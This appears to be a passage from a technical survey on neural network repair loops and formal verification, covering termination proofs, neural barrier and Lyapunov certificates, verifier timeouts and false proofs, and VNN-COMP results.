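Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop might run forever, but argue that it stops with high probability because, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn a function well. This falls short of a proof. The theorem applies to examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution and allows a small error, whereas the loop gets its counterexamples from a solver and certification allows no error.

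Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, used a similar loop on 40 networks from HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative of ACAS Xu. He kept the weights between rounds and retrained for only one pass through the data each time. All the networks he tested met each of eight safety rules. One rule held from the start, and for five others the networks that needed repair took 2.3 to 13 rounds on average, depending on the rule. Another rule demanded a strong left turn near another aircraft even if the previous advice had been a weak right turn. It contradicted some of the training data and took 44 rounds.

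### What a timeout can show

A timeout is not evidence that the loop runs forever, because the loop might have stopped in the next round. In SpecRepair's early results on ACAS Xu, four networks timed out on the rule about distant, slow aircraft, and a fifth ended with the answer "unknown". Boetius and colleagues later repaired all five within the same three-hour limit, after improving how the tool worked with the verifier.

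The time limit also affects how reliable a method appears. Two of the 30 runs by Zavatteri and colleagues took longer than three hours and would have counted as failures under the limit for ACAS Xu. The run that Goldberger and colleagues stopped had made only three modifications, so it gives almost no evidence of how many rounds the loop would have needed.

### Why the loops stop

Boetius and colleagues left open why the loop stops in practice even with an early-exit verifier. In their comparison, worse counterexamples usually led to more repair rounds, but the loop still terminated.

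Another possible explanation is that retraining satisfies the stored constraints by more than required. The margin of 10⁻⁴ would be enough to stop the creeping counterexamples in the proof, but this could take up to 10,000 retrainings. If this explanation is right, gradient training must often far exceed the margin. None of these experiments varied the margin or measured how far training exceeded it.

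Large networks may also be easier to repair because they have more weights to adjust. With the early-exit verifier, repair never failed on the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, which have about 13,000 and 65,000 parameters. It failed on 10% of the collision-detection problems and 8% of the database problems, where the networks have 202 and 321 parameters. But the tasks and rules also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of network size. Extra weights may also explain only why retraining succeeds, not why the loop ends. In the moving-kink example, retraining succeeded in every round because it could move the kink to a new place, but being able to move the kink also kept the loop running.

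The choice of benchmarks probably makes the loop look more reliable than it is. All 28 of SpecRepair's successes on ACAS Xu involved the rule about distant, slow aircraft, which is also the only ACAS Xu rule in the later comparison of verifiers. SpecRepair failed on all three problems with other rules, including one that combined five rules.

The rule about distant aircraft is also easy to satisfy if accuracy doesn't matter. A network breaks it when "clear of conflict" has the highest score, so lowering that output's bias far enough repairs any of the networks, by any margin. The repaired network might then tell the pilot that all is clear when a turn is needed. Muraro's results are the closest to a test of how the rule affects the loop, because he applied several rules to the same family of networks. The loop still stopped for the rule that contradicted the training data, but it took an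 average of 44 rounds, compared with at most 13 for five of the other rules.

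## Neural barrier functions: a loop with a proof of termination

*Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) proves that a version of the loop stops after a bounded number of rounds, without a tolerance or a margin. This version trains a neural network that is used to prove that a control system is safe. To guarantee termination, it changes only the network's last layer.

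### What a barrier function proves

The state x of a control system is a list of numbers, such as a drone's position and speed. At each time step, the system moves from x to a new state f(x). Some states are possible starting points and others are unsafe. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state in a bounded workspace so that three conditions hold:

1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
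3. B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) at every state in the workspace, for some fixed number γ ≥ 0.

By the third condition, a system that starts with B ≤ 0 still has B ≤ 0 after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Unsafe states have B > 0, so the system can never reach one while it stays in the workspace. This argument covers infinitely many steps, which no simulation could do.

For example, the system f(x) = x/2 halves its state at each step. The workspace is the interval [0, 3], the system starts in [0, 1], and the states in [2, 3] are unsafe. With B(x) = x − b and γ = 1/2, the first condition requires b < 2, the second requires b ≥ 1, and the third requires only b ≥ 0, so any b with 1 ≤ b < 2 proves safety.

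A Lyapunov function instead proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point. Abate compares the function to stored energy because it has its minimum only at the resting point and decreases along every nearby path the system can take.

Training a network to be a barrier function uses the same loop as repair, with the three conditions as the specification and the system's states as the inputs. Unlike repair, it has no objective J to minimize. Any valid barrier function proves safety, so the retraining step can use any weights that satisfy the stored constraints.

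### Why the last layer is easier

The network outputs B(x) = Cφ(x) + b, where φ(x) contains the values of the last hidden layer, called features, and C and b are the weights and biases of the last layer. If φ is frozen, φ(x) and φ(f(x)) are fixed for any given state x, so each of the three conditions is a linear inequality in C and b. The valid last layers therefore form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also valid.

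Chen and colleagues give the network m outputs instead of one. The first output must be positive at all unsafe states, all m outputs must be at most zero at the initial states, and a matrix A with no negative entries replaces γ. The extra outputs can make it possible to prove more systems safe. In one of their examples, where each step adds the speed to the position, two linear functions together can prove the system safe, but no single linear function can.

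Safety would only require some output to be positive at each unsafe state, and that output could differ between states. This weaker condition would make the valid set non-convex, so they fix the output in advance. They also freeze A, because the third condition multiplies A by the weights of the last layer.

### Cutting down the set of candidates

The method first trains the whole network, together with A, by gradient descent on sampled states. If the verifier finds a violation, the method freezes everything except the last layer and continues with an analytic center cutting-plane method:

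1. Write down the linear inequalities for all sampled states, and require every weight in the last layer to lie between −R and R. Every valid last layer of this size lies in the set that remains.
2. If the remaining set is empty, stop and report that no valid last layer exists.
3. Otherwise, compute the set's analytic center. This is the point that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the slack in all the inequalities, which keeps it away from every edge.
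4. Use the center as the last layer and run the verifier, which solves 2m + 1 minimization problems, one for each output and condition.
5. If there is no violation, stop with a valid barrier function.
6. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to the samples. Each one contributes an inequality that the center fails, so it cuts the center and everything beyond it out of the remaining set. Go back to step 2.

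The limit R excludes nothing important, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any of the signs.

In the halving example, the only weight is b. With R = 4 and no samples, the center is b = 0. The verifier finds that this candidate fails at the initial state x = 1, where B is 1, so the first cut is b ≥ 1. The slacks are now b + 4, 4 − b and b − 1, and the sum of their logarithms is largest at b = 8/3. This candidate fails at the unsafe state x = 2, where B is −2/3, so the second cut is b < 2. The next center is about 1.47, which is valid.

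Choosing a central point matters because a cut through the center removes a large part of the allowed set. In Seidel and Küfer's example, every constraint was also linear in the weights, but the exchange method never stopped. Minimizing the objective placed each candidate at the edge of the allowed set, where the next constraint could cut off only a sliver.

### The termination theorem

Suppose that the valid last-layer weights contain a full-dimensional ball of some radius ε > 0. Let M be the number of features, so that the last layer has m(M + 1) weights and biases. Chen and colleagues show that the loop then finds a valid last layer after at most

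O((m(M + 1))²/ε²)

rounds, where O hides a constant factor. The result follows from a 1996 theorem by Y. Ye about cutting-plane methods. The intuition is that no cut ever removes a valid point, so the ball always survives, while the set around it keeps shrinking. The loop must find a valid point before the set becomes too small to hold the ball.

The bound grows with the square of the number of weights, whereas the packing bound for a loop with a margin grows exponentially. In the smaller experiment, the last layer has ten features and five outputs, so it has 55 weights and biases. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 30 million rounds times the constant. That is far too many to run, but far fewer than the roughly 10⁷³ rounds that a packing bound with 2RG/δ = 20 would give.

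Nobody knows ε in advance, so the bound can't be computed before the loop runs. The formula also omits R, so ε is meaningful only relative to the size of the box. Doubling R doubles the radius of the largest ball without making the problem any easier. The bound is on the number of rounds, and each round includes a verification that can take exponential time.

Any real violation gives a valid cut, so the counterexamples don't have to be the worst ones. To save time, Chen and colleagues start with a gradient-based falsifier and run the verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing.

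For a ReLU network and piecewise linear dynamics, the earlier argument about last-layer repair already proves termination if the verifier is optimal. The cutting-plane theorem adds a bound that does not depend on the number of linear pieces. It also covers smooth activation functions and curved dynamics, which do not divide into linear pieces.

### When no last layer works

If the remaining set is empty, the constraints from the sampled states cannot all be satisfied. This proves that no last layer is valid with these features and this matrix A, though the system may still be safe.

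This can happen if we extend the workspace of the halving system to [−3, 3] and make the states in [−3, −2] unsafe too. With x as the only feature, B(x) = wx − b, so B(0) is the average of B(−2) and B(2). B must be positive at −2 and 2, which are unsafe, but not at 0, which is an initial state. These three samples therefore rule out every w and b. With |x| as the feature instead, B(x) = |x| − 1.5 proves safety.

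After such a report, Chen and colleagues retrain the whole network with the counterexamples added to the data. They first shrink all the old weights towards zero and add random noise, because training that continues from old weights often generalizes worse than a fresh start. This outer loop has no termination guarantee. It ends without a certificate after a set number of rounds.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes to discover that no valid last layer exists, since it assumes that the valid set contains the ball. But if the loop has run for longer than the bound for some ε, the valid set is either empty or too thin to contain a ball of radius ε.

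### Results with and without fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, an object whose position and speed respond to a force, and on a quadrotor drone with six state variables. Each system was controlled by a ReLU network. They compared the full method with the same outer loop without the cutting-plane step, running each eight times with a two-hour limit. One of their verifiers uses mixed-integer programming, and the other, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the input set where the bounds are too loose.

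| System | Verifier | Success with fine-tuning | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer programming | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 50% | 12.5% |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer programming | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 75% | 12.5% |

The average run time was also lower with fine-tuning on both systems. With only eight runs per setting, a difference of five successes to three could easily be chance, but the quadrotor's six to one is harder to attribute to chance. The table is not a fair comparison of the two verifiers, because α,β-CROWN was slow to find counterexamples and the double integrator needed a smaller workspace with that verifier.

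The failures are compatible with the theorem. A run can reach the two-hour limit because the features exclude every solution or because verification is slow, and the success rates don't show which cause was responsible.

### Earlier work on Lyapunov functions

The cutting-plane idea comes from work on stability. Chen and colleagues credit Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2019) and two 2021 papers by Chen, Fazlyab and others with showing that such a loop is guaranteed to find a Lyapunov function if the candidates form a convex family. A typical family consists of weighted sums of fixed functions, where only the weights vary. The new step in 2024 was to let a neural network learn the fixed functions first.

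A Lyapunov function must equal exactly zero at the resting point. If this has to be achieved by choosing the weights, the set of valid weights is flat and contains no full-dimensional ball. The theorem therefore applies only if the equality is built into the function, for instance by constructing it from functions that are all zero at that point.

### Loops that retrain every weight

Most tools for this task retrain the whole network in each round and have no termination proof. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, acknowledge that their loop might never end with a solution, because it works on a continuous set of states. One reason they found for slow runs was that their first loss function stopped rewarding the network once the samples were correct, so training often produced candidates that only just satisfied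 the conditions and were easy to refute. They added a small, capped reward for satisfying the conditions by more than the minimum. This encourages a margin but doesn't enforce one at every stored state, so the margin proof does not apply.

The software tool FOSSIL implements this kind of loop. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, ran it on 13 benchmarks with ten random starting networks each. It succeeded from every starting network on ten of the benchmarks. On seven benchmarks it needed fewer than two rounds on average, and on four of those it always succeeded in the first round.

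The three benchmarks with failures were also the three that took the most rounds:

| Benchmark | State variables | Average rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 8.3 | 90% |
| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 11.2 | 70% |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 17.4 | 80% |

Each round can include up to 1,000 passes through the training data. Kranzlmüller and colleagues' method trains directly on a verifier's bounds, so it has no separate verification step. It succeeded in every run. On the benchmark with eight state variables, it averaged 1.0 seconds, compared with 47.7 for FOSSIL. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19 seconds.

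Other researchers keep the loop and try to make its rounds faster or fewer. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) speeds up verification by penalizing differences in the pattern of active neurons between nearby points on the boundary B = 0. The boundary then crosses fewer linear pieces, so the verifier has fewer to check.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, aim for fewer rounds. Their network marks out a region that must contain only safe states and that the system must never leave. They use an ensemble of decision trees to estimate where the violating regions are, and draw many counterexamples from each, because a gradient search finds isolated violations and can miss whole areas. The method calls the verifier only after several attempts have found no violation.

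They compared this with a loop that uses a gradient search, averaging over three random starting networks:

| Task | Verifier calls, gradient search | Verifier calls, enumeration | Total time, gradient search | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | – | 6.3 | Timeout | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4.7 | 2.0 | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
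| Robot arm | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

On the robot arm, enumeration also certified 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49%. On the cart and pole, it certified 45.0%, slightly less than the gradient search's 45.9%. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved edges of the violating regions, which the trees' rectangular boxes fit poorly. The loop has an iteration limit and can end without a certificate. In a separate test on the robot arm, a version that sampled counterexamples at random reached its limit of 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed about 2,100.

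### An exact stopping test

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains Lyapunov functions with a verifier that goes through every linear piece of a ReLU network. Checking the corners of the pieces is enough to show that the network is positive. The slope is constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the system's dynamics to check that the function decreases.

The verifier returns counterexamples from all the pieces that violate a condition. In an early round for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, it found the first counterexample after 2.4 seconds and all 221 after 11.8. In a late round, it found the only remaining counterexample in 2.7 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 47.3 seconds.

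FOSSIL was faster on the smallest versions of an epidemic model, taking 2.6 seconds for three connected groups of people, compared with 7.0 for Hyperlyve. With eight, nine and ten groups, FOSSIL reached the one-hour limit, while Hyperlyve took 30, 17 and 77 seconds. The two tools trained different kinds of networks, so the differences in time cannot be attributed to the verifier alone.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their verifier, if it can split pieces without limit, accepts a network exactly when the network is a valid Lyapunov function. The loop can therefore stop as soon as training produces a valid function. But they do not prove that training ever will, and there is no upper limit on how long a single check of the decrease condition can take. In practice, the verifier skips a box extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction around the resting point, because rounding errors make the condition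 impossible to check there.

### What the guarantee costs

Freezing the features removes most of a neural network's flexibility. Gradient training chooses the features using finitely many samples, without guaranteeing that a valid last layer exists for them. More features and outputs make a solution more likely but also raise the bound on the number of rounds. The quadrotor network has 210 weights and biases in its last layer, nearly four times as many as the double integrator's, so its bound is almost 15 times as large for the same ε.

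FOSSIL's record shows that a loop can do well without a termination guarantee, at least on small systems. But a timeout does not show whether any network of the same shape would work. The cutting-plane loop can prove that its current features are inadequate, which is a clear reason to train new ones.

The two approaches could also be combined. Much of Hyperlyve's work is finding the linear pieces, and it must repeat the search every round because training moves them. If the hidden layers were frozen, one search would be enough for the whole cutting-plane phase, and a round that finds 221 counterexamples would supply 221 cuts at once.

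## Verifiers that time out or report false violations

The termination proofs in the earlier sections assume that the verifier always returns a correct verdict. Real verifiers use approximations and have time limits. If a verifier answers "unknown" or reports a spurious counterexample, the repair loop can run forever on a network that is already correct. The loop will also stop with a faulty network if a rounding error or a bug produces a false proof.

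### A stall on a correct network

Two hidden neurons are enough to produce the stall:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x in [0, 1] and the rule y ≥ 0.

The two neurons cancel, so the output is 0.5 for every input. Suppose the verifier uses simple interval bounds, which treat the neurons as independent. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes a lower bound of −1 for their difference and −0.5 for the output. No input can produce an output of −0.5, because one neuron would have to be 0 while the other was 1, and the two are always equal.

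Suppose the verifier falsely reports a violation at x = 1, where the network outputs 0.5. The penalty max(0, −0.5) and its gradient are both zero, so retraining leaves the weights unchanged and the next round is identical. Hard constraints don't help, because the current weights already satisfy the new one. The termination proofs assume that every counterexample rules out the weights it was found for, and a spurious one does not.

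In general, let m(θ) be the true minimum of the satisfaction function over the input set, and let e(θ) be the verifier's error, the distance between m(θ) and the lower bound that the verifier computes. The verifier can prove the specification only if m(θ) ≥ e(θ), so the loop stops only at weights that satisfy this inequality. In the example, m(θ) is 0.5 and e(θ) is 1, so the verifier cannot prove the specification.

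A large enough margin can close this gap. Suppose retraining can change the constant 0.5 and must satisfy the rule by a margin of 1. Retraining then raises the constant to 1, the interval bound becomes zero, and the loop stops. With a margin of 0.9, the bound is −0.1 and the loop stalls again. For a deep network, nobody knows the necessary margin in advance, because the error in the bound changes with the weights. Without a margin, the optimal repair often leaves no slack, so even a small error prevents a proof.

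### Why exact verification is expensive

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that show where the difficulty comes from. Each problem encodes a logical formula as a network, with the formula's true-or-false variables represented by inputs between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, which no known method can do.

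Most modern verifiers use branch and bound, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a search tree. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound proves nothing, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. With k undecided neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases, and a linear program can settle each exactly, so for ReLU networks the search always ends if it has enough time.

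A verifier can also split the input set. In the example, halving [0, 1] gives each neuron a range of width 0.5, so the lower bound on each half is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which proves the rule. Pieces of width w give a bound of 0.5 − w. If the constant were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the proof would take 1,000 pieces. If it were zero, the network would still satisfy the rule, but the bound would be −w on every piece and the splitting would never end. Retraining with a margin therefore also reduces the computation needed for the last verification.

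Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how their tool α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions and traces these back to the inputs. On [0, 1], both neurons equal x, so they cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. On [−1, 1], the neurons can be on or off, and ReLU(x) lies between αx and (x + 1)/2 for any α from 0 to 1. The output is then at least (α − 1/2)x. The minimum of this bound over the interval is 0 for α = 1/2, which is enough for a proof, but −0.5 for α = 0 or α = 1. The tool uses gradient ascent to search for good values of α, and it can bound tens of thousands of input boxes at once.

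### How often verifiers run out of time

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organizers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95.4%. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 93.8%. The main track grew from 16 groups of problems to 24 between the two years, so the lower percentage does not show that the tool got worse.

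| Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Neural safety certificates | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image networks | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Image networks with certified training | – | 38 of 60 |

The overall solve rates make verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the problems from 2026 concern two small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems. It solved 90.9% of the remaining problems.

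Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Stalls like the one Goldberger and colleagues encountered would probably be much rarer with these tools.

Larger image networks still cause many timeouts, even after certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds in the training loss. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 checks (5%) overall, and on 14.3% for the network with the most timeouts. It proved that network robust on 60.3% of the test images, so the true share could be between 60.3% and 74.6%. The range for a narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so either network could be more robust.

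A repair loop can't stop until the verifier has proved every property. Each MNIST problem in Boetius and colleagues' experiments combined 25 images. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a timeout, all 25 checks would finish only 28% of the time.

Retraining can also make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. One group of competition problems comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons. An ordinary retraining loss does not penalize such weights.

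### Solvers with a numerical error

Systems with sines, exponentials or other smooth functions need different solvers. One of them, dReal, allows a numerical error δ. If dReal finds that no counterexample exists, this is a proof. If it reports one, the point is certain to break the rule only when the constraints are loosened by δ, so it may be spurious.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses dReal to find counterexamples in a training loop. The network approximates a function that describes which states a system can reach, and its error in that function's defining equation must be at most ε. After each counterexample, the method fine-tunes the network on new samples nearby. Training continues until the largest error on the samples stays below 95% of ε. The remaining 5% is a margin that can absorb dReal's error if δ is smaller than 0.05ε,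 although training checks the margin only at sampled points.

For a Lyapunov function, no margin works near the resting point, because the decrease the solver must confirm shrinks to zero there. If a system halves its state x at each step and V(x) = x², each step changes V by −(3/4)x². With δ = 0.001, the solver may report a violation at any x within about 0.037 of zero, even though V decreases as required there. Multiplying V by 100 makes this region ten times narrower but does not remove it.

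Verifiers that compute bounds have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues get around it in two ways, both of which let the loop stop by proving a slightly weaker property. For systems in continuous time, they check the decrease in V only where V lies between two positive levels. This proves that the system reaches the small region below the lower level, but not that it settles at the resting point. For systems in discrete time, they allow a tolerance. Their sample code requires the next value of V to be less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the system stays in the verified region, repeated steps bring V down to about 10⁻⁵ or less, but the proof doesn't cover what happens below that level.

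### False proofs

Rounding can cause false alarms as well as false proofs. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organizers found counterexamples that broke the rule on one machine and satisfied it on another. If retraining cannot reproduce a violation the verifier found, the repair loop stalls as it does on a spurious counterexample. Using a margin larger than the rounding differences prevents this.

In 2026, the organizers changed their rules to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the specification exactly. They recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If that output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still gets full points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

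Some tools report a proof when they have only failed to find a counterexample. SobolBox samples the input set, improves the most extreme points it finds, and reports "safe" if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer calls this result high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers in 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 433 problems and found counterexamples for the other 647. SobolBox reported 795 proofs, so at least 362 of them contradict a counterexample. A repair loop that relied on SobolBox could have stopped with a faulty network in any of those cases.

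The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to expose false proofs. It contains networks with hidden counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 problems, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. The organizers did not penalize these proofs when they checked counterexamples without tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the total number of incorrect results rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, which suggests that the additional incorrect results were these proofs.

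In 2026, the organizers penalized eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's on a new set of 60 SoundnessBench problems. Some of these penalties may have been for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. In the main track, PyRAT solved 2,679 problems and Vibecheck solved 3,108, and neither had any penalized answers. Vibecheck came second overall and is "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had AI write the code.

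The absence of recorded errors is still weak evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a reported proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer problems in 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the designers had removed the problems for which a strong gradient search found a counterexample, so the competition would probably not have detected false proofs.

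A false proof does harm only in the round that ends the loop, so running a second, independent verifier once on the final network is a precaution that takes little extra computation. A stronger precaution is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Checking, splitting and longer time limits

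The fastest remedy for false violations is to run the real network on every reported point. This takes one evaluation per point and keeps spurious counterexamples out of retraining. Rejecting a false violation does not prove that the property holds, so the loop must then split the problem further, give the verifier more time or stop with the answer "unknown".

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use a small network to show how checking and splitting work together. The network's output must be at least −2.5 on the unit square. The bound for the whole problem misses this requirement by 2.1, but the point reported as a violation actually satisfies it. The verifier splits the problem in two, gets a false alarm on each part, and splits both again. Of the four new parts, two satisfy the requirement,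 one gives another false alarm, and one contains a real counterexample.

Their tool, Oliva, first examines the parts most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how low the bound is and how many splits have already tightened it. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than earlier methods for MNIST networks and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10 networks. The gains were largest when a counterexample existed. In a repair loop, Oliva would mainly speed up the early rounds, because the last round has to examine every part regardless of order.

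Longer time limits can restore the guarantee for verifiers that split on neurons, since every call would eventually finish. A simple policy is to start with a short limit and double it after each "unknown". Even if the verifier restarts from scratch each time, the total time is less than three times that of a single run without a limit. That single run can still take exponentially long.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use a verifier that divides the state space into boxes and stops splitting them at a minimum size. Every call therefore ends, but some boxes may remain undecided even if the network is correct. The method draws new training data from these boxes. The training loss includes a small constant that rewards satisfying the barrier conditions strictly, so the new data can change the weights even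 where the network is already correct.

The verifier bounds the network's value, its slope and the system's motion separately, ignoring how they depend on each other. This also caused the false alarm in the two-neuron example. Wang and colleagues accept the imprecision because exact solvers had only handled networks of about 20 neurons. They also warn of deadlocks in training, where an improvement at some points causes violations at others. A second network guides the training to avoid these deadlocks.

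### Reusing earlier proofs

Verification in one round often repeats work from earlier rounds. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out and skip them in later queries. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster in tasks such as finding the largest safe perturbation around an input.

The proof that reusing earlier conclusions is safe requires both queries to use the same network, and the later query may only narrow the inputs or the undesired outputs. The method can therefore help within a round, for example when the verifier checks smaller and smaller parts of the input set. After retraining, the old conclusions may be false, and reusing them could produce a false proof. If repair changes only the last layer, combinations that no input can produce remain impossible, but the verifier must recheck those it excluded because of the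 output.

A verifier can always safely reuse the way an earlier search divided the problem, as long as it computes new bounds for every part. This saves time if retraining has changed the network only slightly.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

The stall occurred because ordinary retraining uses the network's output on stored inputs, while the verifier computes a lower bound on the output over a whole set of inputs. Certified training removes this mismatch by putting the bound into the loss, which therefore stays positive until the verifier can prove the specification. Gradient descent can minimize this loss because the bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable in the weights.

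In the two-neuron example, give both neurons the same output weight a:

y = a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The interval bound is 0.5 − |a|, which is −0.5 at a = 1. Training on the bound lowers a to 0.5, and the verifier then proves the rule. The output stays at 0.5 throughout, so training changes only how easy the network is to verify.

Bounds over a large input set may be too loose to guide training. Certified training with branch and bound (CT-BaB) therefore divides the set into boxes, trains on the bound for each box, and splits the boxes that remain unproved. Each split tightens the bounds, so the network has to change less to pass verification.

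This prevents a spurious counterexample from stalling the loop, but it does not guarantee termination. Gradient descent can get stuck with a positive loss, and there may be no network of that shape that satisfies the specification. The best results so far, such as those of Kranzlmüller and colleagues on barrier functions, are for small systems.

Networks trained for one verifier may remain hard for others. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 problems about the stability of a simulated drone whose controller and Lyapunov function came from CT-BaB. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. PyRAT and NNV found some of the counterexamples but proved none of the 68.

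Certified training can also reduce accuracy, especially for strict specifications. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition, certified-trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255, labeled 83.5% of unmodified test images correctly. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labeled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on 35.5%.

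## Specifications that no network of the given shape can satisfy

When no weights satisfy the specification, the repair loop can still end by proving this, provided that the weights are bounded and the retraining step can recognize constraints that have no solution. Otherwise, it may run forever.

### A rule that needs a weight of 100

Take a network with one weight w and the output

y = w·ReLU(x), with the rule y ≥ 1 for every x in [g, 1].

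The output is smallest at x = g, so the rule requires w ≥ 1/g. If g = 0.01, w must be at least 100, so a network whose weights are limited to 10 cannot satisfy the rule.

Let J = |w|, so the loop starts at w = 0. Every input then violates the rule by 1, and the verifier might return x = 1. Retraining sets w to 1, which makes x = 0.01 the worst input. Correcting the output at x = 0.01 requires a weight of 100, so an exact solver finds that no allowed weight satisfies the two stored constraints, and the loop stops. The input 0.01 alone would have been enough to prove this.

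The outcome changes if w has no limit and the rule covers the interval (0, 1], which excludes zero. No weight is large enough, because the rule fails at every positive x below 1/w. Yet any finite list of counterexamples can be corrected by setting w = 1/x, where x is the smallest counterexample on the list. If the verifier always returns x = 1/(2w), retraining sets w to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the reported violation stays at 1/2 forever. Adding the input x = 0 would immediately show that no weight works, since the output there is zero for every w.

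A closed and bounded input set does not prevent such a run if the weights can grow. Let three hidden neurons share one weight w ≥ 1:

y = 1/2 − ReLU(wx) + 2ReLU(wx − 1) − ReLU(wx − 2), with x in [0, 1], the rule y ≥ 0 and J = w.

For every allowed weight w, the output has a narrow dip to −1/2 at x = 1/w, which violates the specification. An optimal verifier returns the bottom of the dip as a counterexample, and retraining multiplies w by 1.5, which moves the dip closer to zero, where there is no counterexample yet. If w has no upper bound, this continues forever, and the violation is the same size in every round. If w cannot exceed 10, no allowed weight satisfies all the counterexamples once the sixth is added.

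### Why finitely many inputs are enough

Suppose the allowed weights form a closed and bounded set, the constraint function g(θ, x) is continuous, and no allowed weights satisfy the specification. A finite list of inputs then proves the impossibility:

1. For any weights θ, some input x violates the specification.
2. Because g is continuous, x also violates it for all weights sufficiently close to θ. The input therefore rules out a whole neighborhood of θ.
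3. These neighborhoods together cover the set of allowed weights.
4. If open neighborhoods cover a closed and bounded set, finitely many of them already cover it. The inputs that belong to these neighborhoods rule out all the weights.

If the constraints are linear in n weights and no choice of weights satisfies them all, Helly's theorem shows that some n + 1 inputs are enough to prove it. For example, the barrier function wx − b in the earlier section had two weights, w and b, and three samples were enough to rule it out.

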